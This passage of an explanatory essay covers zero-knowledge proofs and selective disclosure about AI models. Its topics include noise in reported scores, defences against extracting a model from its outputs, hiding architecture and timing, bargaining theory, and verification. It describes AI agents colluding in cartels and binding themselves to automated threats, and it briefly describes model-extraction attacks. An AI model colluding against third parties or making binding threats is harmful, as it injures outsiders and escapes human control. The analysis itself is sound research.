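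Adding random noise to the result gives a finer answer while hiding the exact value. If the noise is typically about 20 points, the true score behind a reported 940 could easily be 920 or 960. But an evaluator who gets fresh noise each time can average 100 answers to the same question and reduce the error to about 2 points. The developer must therefore reuse the same noise for the same question or limit the number of questions. The two sides must also choose the random number together, as with the training seed, or the developer could pick noise that improves its score. Even fairly chosen noise causes some wrong decisions. If it follows the usual bell curve, a model with a true score of 940 would fall below a pass mark of 920 about 16% of the time.

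Carlini and colleagues considered similar limits for the model's answers. Adding noise to the token scores would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. A provider could limit the number of requests that use bonuses, but it would have to track them across all accounts, since one attacker can open many. Such tracking threatens customers' privacy. The limit also must not depend on the model's width, or customers could work out the width from it.

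Another of their defences makes the model look wider than it is. They added columns to GPT-2's last matrix and multiplied them by random numbers, which made the width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. The changes were too small to affect the predictions much. A provider who also proves its answers would have to include the extra columns and random numbers in the committed model.

### Hiding the architecture and the timing

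A provider can hide the number of layers by padding every proof to the same length. Making a 60-layer model look like one with 100 layers takes the prover about two-thirds more work. Recursion can hide the proof's original size without padding. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) combines the proofs for a version of the DeepSeek language model into a single proof of constant size. A larger model still takes longer to prove, so the proving time could reveal the model's size.

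Hiding the whole architecture takes more computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that it usually requires more constraints and leaves fewer opportunities to optimise the prover for a particular design. It can also make the proof harder to trust, because outsiders can't inspect a secret circuit for missing constraints. In the training proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, only the description of the architecture is secret, so outsiders can inspect the checking program. They still have to check that it rejects strange descriptions.

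To hide the timing from customers, the provider can release every proof a fixed time after the request. If proofs normally take between 8 and 10 seconds, it could send each one after 15. This needs almost no extra computation, but everyone has to wait longer, and a proof that takes more than 15 seconds still reveals something. The delay also doesn't help against an intruder who can measure the processor directly. Protecting against that requires a constant-time prover, which performs the same operations and reads memory in the same pattern whatever the weights are. Such a prover can't skip zeros, so the developer loses some of the optimisations that make proofs practical.

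### Is selective disclosure safer?

Selective disclosure is much safer for a model's weights than full transparency. An evaluator who receives only a proof can't run the model, retrain it or pass it on, whereas the developer can do nothing about a copied model. Proofs do leak information that complete secrecy would protect, through the facts they prove and through their size, timing and failures, but the developer can limit these leaks.

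The evaluator gives up the most for this safety. It loses little by not having the weights if it only needs to know whether a model is the tested one or stayed below a limit. But proved facts are a poor substitute for the weights when it is looking for faults that nobody has described yet.

| Exposure under full transparency | Effect of selective disclosure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator copies the weights | removes it, if the proof really is zero-knowledge | theft from the developer's own machines, and imitation from the answers |
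| Someone retrains the model without safeguards | removes it for people who see only proofs and answers | prompts that get around the safeguards |
| Attackers use the weights to find failing inputs | reduces it | trial and error, and attacks developed on open models |
| Outsiders read private training data | reduces it | memorised passages in answers, and proved facts that single out a person |
| Competitors learn the architecture and training methods | reduces it for training methods, but most systems leave the architecture exposed | the number of layers and approximate size, even in some systems that hide the architecture |
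| Other states learn secrets from the model or its data | reduces it | whatever the answers and the proved facts reveal |
| Customers recover parts of the model from its answers | leaves it | the same attacks as without proofs |

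## Does selective disclosure help distrustful parties cooperate?

Proving chosen facts about a model reveals much less than handing over its weights, so rivals who would never show each other their models might still exchange proofs. Whether this helps them reach a deal depends on what is preventing one. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish between parties lacking information about each other and parties being unable to make credible promises and threats. Some of the scholars they cite argue that rational parties fail to cooperate only when at least one of these problems is present. Proofs can supply much of the missing information, but by themselves they do little to make promises and threats credible.

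### How a good deal fails

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the first obstacle with two countries that dispute a territory. In a version with numbers added, the territory is worth 1, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong, and country 1 thinks the chance of this is one in four. Country 1 makes a single offer, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight.

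A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it rejects any smaller share. A weak one accepts 0.2.

| Country 1 offers | If country 2 is weak | If country 2 is strong | Country 1 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | accepts, country 1 keeps 0.4 | accepts, country 1 keeps 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | accepts, country 1 keeps 0.8 | fights, country 1 expects 0.2 | 0.65 |

Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 goes to war. The war leaves country 2 with an expected 0.6 and country 1 with an expected 0.2, so both would have preferred a split that gave country 2 0.7 and country 1 0.3. Country 2 can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak country would say the same. With these numbers, country 1 makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds.

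Trade has the same problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that every sale that would benefit both goes through. Programs can fail this way too. Mike Lewis and colleagues found in 2017 that a program trained to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people.

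Country 2 could let inspectors count its tanks, but they would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. If country 1 made a surprise attack there, it would gain another 0.1 and country 2 would lose 0.15. Country 1 would lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack on a guess. If a strong country 2 admits the inspectors, it gets the better offer of 0.6 and then loses 0.15 in the attack. That leaves 0.45, less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI systems to face similar choices if they can prove something about themselves only by showing their source code or all their weights.

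### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton, who work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, propose that each party hand its decisions to a device, which one can think of as a program. The device reads the other parties' devices and then decides whether to disclose its owner's secret to each of them and what action to take. All parties submit their devices at the same time. The devices follow two rules:

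1. If every device is the agreed one, they disclose their secrets to each other and carry out the agreed plan.
2. If one party has submitted a different device, the others keep their secrets from that party and punish it.

In the example, country 2's device would admit the inspectors only if country 1's device was committed to offering a strong country 0.7 and not exploiting the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome that is feasible and "interim individually rational". An outcome is feasible if some joint plan of action produces it, possibly with the help of a shared random signal. It is interim individually rational if each party, knowing its own secret but not the others', expects at least as much from the plan as it could get if the others punished it as harshly as possible. No party then gains by submitting a different device. These outcomes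 include efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for parties who can't verify each other's secrets. Her version needs a third condition, that no party would gain by lying about its secret. A plan that gives 0.7 to country 2 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak fails this condition, because a weak country would claim to be strong. Verified disclosure prevents this lie, so the condition is no longer needed.

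An efficient outcome can leave one party worse off. Under that plan, country 1 keeps 0.7 three times out of four and 0.3 otherwise, an average of 0.6, compared with the 0.65 it expected without the devices. It accepts the plan only because country 2's device would otherwise reject every offer, and the resulting war would leave country 1 with an average of 0.5. The devices prevent the war, but they also let country 2 make a threat it couldn't make before. Another plan would give country 2 either 0.6 or 0.2 and leave country 1 with 0.7 on average. The theorem allows both plans, and the parties still have to agree on one.

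The devices in the theorem cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so a single different character in the code would trigger the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the other would. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating the other. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)^(−2) − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% for ε = 0.01.

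The result assumes that every device is readable and binding, every disclosure is true, and all parties trust the same random signal and start from the same estimates of each other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that today's institutions and AI systems lack such abilities, and they offer the result as an ideal to work towards. Reading a program can also reveal its owner's secret, so they suggest that copies of the programs could meet in a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another party had refused to disclose. They mention secure multi-party computation as a possible way to build the box.

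### What a proof can and cannot supply

A zero-knowledge proof could do some of what the device does. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton note that country 2 wouldn't need a conditional device if it could reveal its strength without its weak point. It would prove that it is strong, country 1 would offer 0.6, and they wouldn't fight. Someone would still have to vouch for an army's data, since a proof about a list of tanks doesn't show that the tanks exist. Vouching for the data is easier with a model because the weights themselves are data. A developer can prove the model's score on a dangerous-request test without showing a rival how to build the model or get around its safeguards.

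A proof can't bind anyone's later conduct. This is easy to miss because cryptographers and bargaining theorists use the word "commitment" for different things. In bargaining theory, a country commits to peace by making war impossible or against its own interest. A cryptographic commitment, as *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines it, only fixes data, so a developer that commits to its March weights can still train a more dangerous model in June.

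Dafoe and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that information alone may not be enough for cooperation. Suppose two developers can each pause or continue. If both pause, each gets 3, and if both continue, each gets 1. If only one continues, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both already know all of this, so proving more facts about their models would not change what they choose.

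Proofs become useful if the developers choose each month whether to pause. A developer that continues while the other pauses gains 2 in the first month, but loses 2 in every later month if the other notices and stops pausing too. These losses deter cheating only if the other developer can detect it, and a proof about declared training runs doesn't reveal an undeclared one.

A party can also partly bind itself to a rule it keeps hidden. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell how Goethe sold a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked his publisher for a bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much. With their protocol, Goethe could have done without the lawyer by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the price, waiting for the bid, and then proving that his answer followed from the committed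 price. A publisher who bid too little would have learned only that the bid was too low. The protocol works for any fixed rule, such as the one by which a company chooses its customers, and the company can prove in advance that the rule has some property, such as ignoring nationality. If the company breaks its rule, the other side finds out, but any punishment has to come from a court, a regulator or angry customers.

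### Hardware that carries out the deal

Trusted hardware can also carry out some deals itself. An inventor who wants an investor's money has to explain the invention first, and the investor can then use it without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose letting two AI agents, one for each side, negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor together; otherwise it deletes everything.

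Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Ordinarily, the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40. In the protected negotiation, the two agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. A developer could sell a training method in the same way.

The hardware has to be secure enough for the value of the secret. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each break-in has a probability p of being noticed and the penalty is C, they consider a secret safe up to a value of

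k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With a detection probability of p = 0.5 and a penalty of $10 million, one provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, and a scheme that takes three colluders to break can protect one worth $210 million. But if someone who owns the machines can tap their memory unnoticed, p is close to zero, and so is the value that can be protected. The proposal is a theoretical model that nobody has tested in real negotiations, and some of its authors work for cryptocurrency companies. It also covers only exchanges that the hardware can complete on the spot, which excludes a promise to pause training for a year.

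### How silence becomes informative

Each party's choice of what to prove may be less free than it looks. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that when proving a fact takes no money or effort, nearly everyone ends up revealing it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang call this unravelling in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024).

Suppose a buyer wants to license a model whose quality only its developer knows. The model is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10 to the buyer, who pays what he expects it to be worth.

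1. If every developer stays silent, the buyer pays the average, 5. The developer of the best model can get 10 by proving its quality, so it does.
2. The buyer now knows that a silent developer's model is worth 0 or 5, and pays 2.5. The developer of the middle model can get 5, so it provides a proof too.
3. Only the worst developer is still silent, and the buyer pays nothing.

The worst developer has proved nothing and revealed everything. No law forced anyone to disclose, and every proof could have been perfectly zero-knowledge.

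The cost of a proof can stop this process. The next table starts again from a market in which everyone is silent.

| Cost of a proof | Best developer | Middle developer | Price without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proves, keeps 9 | proves, keeps 4 | 0 |
| 3 | proves, keeps 7 | stays silent, because 5 − 3 is less than 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | stays silent, because 10 − 6 is less than 5 | stays silent | 5 |

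The outcome also depends on what buyers assume about silent developers. If a proof costs 3, the middle developer stays silent as long as the buyer pays 2.5 for an unproved model. If the buyer assumed that every silent developer had a worthless model, he would pay nothing, and the middle developer would prove its model's quality and keep 2 after paying for the proof. Both situations are stable, so a change in what buyers assume could be enough to start the unravelling.

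Doubt about who can make a proof also protects developers who don't offer one. Suppose half of all developers can't prove anything, for reasons unrelated to quality. The silent group then contains all the worst models and half of each of the others, so its average model is worth 3.75. Developers of the worst models get that price because buyers can't tell them apart from honest companies that can't make a proof. If only 5% of developers can't make one, the price falls to about 0.68.

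The process stops partway if developers can prove only a coarse statement. Suppose they can prove only that a model is worth at least 5. The developers of the best and middle models both do so, and the buyer, who can't tell the two apart, pays 7.5 for either. The buyer can still identify the worst model. The process also stops if buyers don't draw conclusions from a developer's silence.

Ali and colleagues study a different obstacle: the other side could use the disclosed fact to take the whole gain from the deal. A customer who proves that she would pay up to 10 will be charged 10, so she has no reason to prove it. They show that such situations can end in full disclosure, none, or almost anything in between. In the war example, a strong country hides its weak point for a similar reason, although it would be willing to prove its strength if it could do so without revealing the weak point.

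### Do cheap proofs erode the secrecy they protect?

Proofs keep a model's weights secret, but they probably do put pressure on developers to disclose some facts, such as test scores. A developer of a good model gains by proving its safety score or the absence of pirated books from its training data, and each new proof makes the developers who stay silent look worse. Two of the obstacles to disclosure are already shrinking. For the models that FlashProve supports, proving a test score now costs little compared with a large contract. Developers of other models can still reasonably say that no prover supports theirs, but they will lose that excuse once one does.

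This is good for a buyer who wants to avoid a bad model. It is less good for an honest developer with a legitimate reason to stay silent, such as a confidentiality agreement with a data supplier, because the buyer can't tell this developer from one with something to hide. Each fact that developers come to prove routinely also adds to what a rival can piece together from repeated proofs.

Lawmakers have faced this problem with genetic tests. If customers may show good results to an insurer, those who show nothing look like bad risks. Ali and colleagues recount that this worry was part of the reason the US Congress prohibited health insurers in 2008 from basing their contracts on genetic test results. AI regulators could similarly decide which facts companies may ask each other to prove. They could also limit the proofs to coarse thresholds, though this would still expose developers who fall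 below them.

Developers can also lose by keeping too much discretion over what they disclose. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a party that announces one test publicly, can secretly run more, and shows only the results it likes. They find that if the other side is unsure enough about how many extra tests are possible, this party may do worse than if it could commit to a disclosure rule in advance. A developer with a good model may therefore want an outside evaluator to choose the test and limit the number of attempts.

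### Cartels and threats

Cooperation between two parties can harm a third. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion, along with conflict and failures to coordinate, among the main ways groups of AI systems could cause harm.

Secret price agreements often collapse because each member can give customers discounts without the others knowing. With these tools, a company could prove to the rest of a cartel that every invoice last month was at or above the agreed price, without naming any customers. The members could even use an interactive proof, like the one with the square roots. Its record wouldn't convince anyone who wasn't there, so it would be of little use to a prosecutor.

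In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, disclosure helps two parties cooperate but can harm a third. Two firms compete for a prize, and both pay their bids, whoever wins. If the prize is worth 0.8 to one and 0.6 to the other, they bid 0.32 and 0.18 in the usual equilibrium, for a total of 0.5. With conditional disclosure, they can show each other their valuations, and the firm that values the prize less bids nothing while the other wins with a tiny bid. Both are better off. This is a clear gain if the bids stand for wasted effort in a race, but if they are payments to a seller, the firms have formed a bidding ring and the seller loses almost all its revenue.

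A party can also use truthful disclosure to steer someone. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses between two branches of a game by comparing the worst outcome of each. The other player truthfully commits to a move on the left branch. This rules out the outcome that had deterred the cautious player, so she goes left, and the other player gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

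Binding promises are more dangerous than proofs, because a party can bind itself to a threat as easily as to a concession. Suppose a strong country 2 binds itself to a program that starts a war unless country 2 gets 0.75 of the territory. Country 1 would do better to give in, since the remaining 0.25 is more than the 0.2 it expects from fighting. A program that demands 0.35 for country 1 would also succeed on its own. But if both countries bind themselves at the same moment, their demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole territory, and the war starts automatically.

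### Reasons to build the tools early

DiGiovanni and Clifton still want researchers to work on such devices now. They expect AI agents to make important decisions on people's behalf, and think that agents trained by different companies may not understand each other's binding rules unless the companies coordinate beforehand. Demand could also arise suddenly. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that OpenAI has raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures", and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down together, but none of them finds slowing down alone attractive. To slow down together, they would need credible evidence about each other's work. The developers of one proposed system for proving facts about large training runs think a demonstration alone could take about three years, so work that starts only when a crisis comes would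 be too late.

It seems sensible to develop proofs of facts first and to be much slower with devices that punish automatically, because two automated threats can start a war and a proof that a model passed a test can't. This order doesn't reduce the risk from the cartel, which needs only proofs of facts. Competition authorities would have to treat an exchange of proofs about prices like an exchange of the price lists themselves.

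### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, past negotiations focused on missiles, submarines and bombers, partly because checking the warheads themselves might have exposed classified information. One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures a warhead and displays only whether it passes, but both sides then have to trust the machine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify.

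Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, designed a test that never records the secret in the first place. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host prepares two sets of neutron detectors in secret. Each already contains a count at every position, the "negative" of the image that the reference warhead would produce.
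2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through both warheads and adds to the counts.
4. The inspector reads the totals. If the warheads match, every position shows about the same number.

Suppose that number is 5,000. The host preloads 3,800 where the reference warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake that lets 1,500 through brings it to 5,300, which stands out because chance variation in such a count is typically about 70.

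The host could preload one set to suit the fake, but the inspector's choice would put that set behind the reference warhead half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The odds of catching a cheat in each round are the same as in the proof about square roots. The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports a later experiment by Sébastien Philippe and colleagues that compared real objects this way.

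Several features of the warhead protocol carry over to AI models. The host fixes its preparations before the inspector makes a random choice, just as a developer should commit to its weights before an evaluator draws the test questions. The test also compares an object with an accepted template, which Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe as template matching. A proof of inference similarly compares today's model with the one tested in March. Such a comparison shows only that two objects match, so the inspector needs another way to confirm that the template is genuine, just as the evaluator has to test the March model.

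Software is in some respects easier to verify than a warhead. A digital proof contains no random noise, anyone can check it remotely, and the chance of accepting a false statement is far below 5%. But a warhead is a single physical object, so once inspectors have confirmed that it is real, they can seal it, watch it and see it dismantled. A developer can delete a model in front of witnesses and still keep a copy on a pocket-sized disk. A proof about a model's weights therefore can't show how many copies exist or where they are, which is much of what an arms inspector wants to know.

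Agreements between states to limit AI would face both hidden copies and doubtful evidence. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that the rules rival governments can agree on will depend largely on what they can verify. Verification can deter cheating without making it impossible. If a government gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if caught, a detection chance above 10% is enough. Cankaya proposes mainly rerunning randomly chosen computations in sealed rooms, and tentatively keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" in case they mature. A rerun may fail to match the original because of cheating or a faulty chip. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if a cheat can always blame the hardware, inspections won't deter cheating. The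 governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more each must disclose until the cause is clear.
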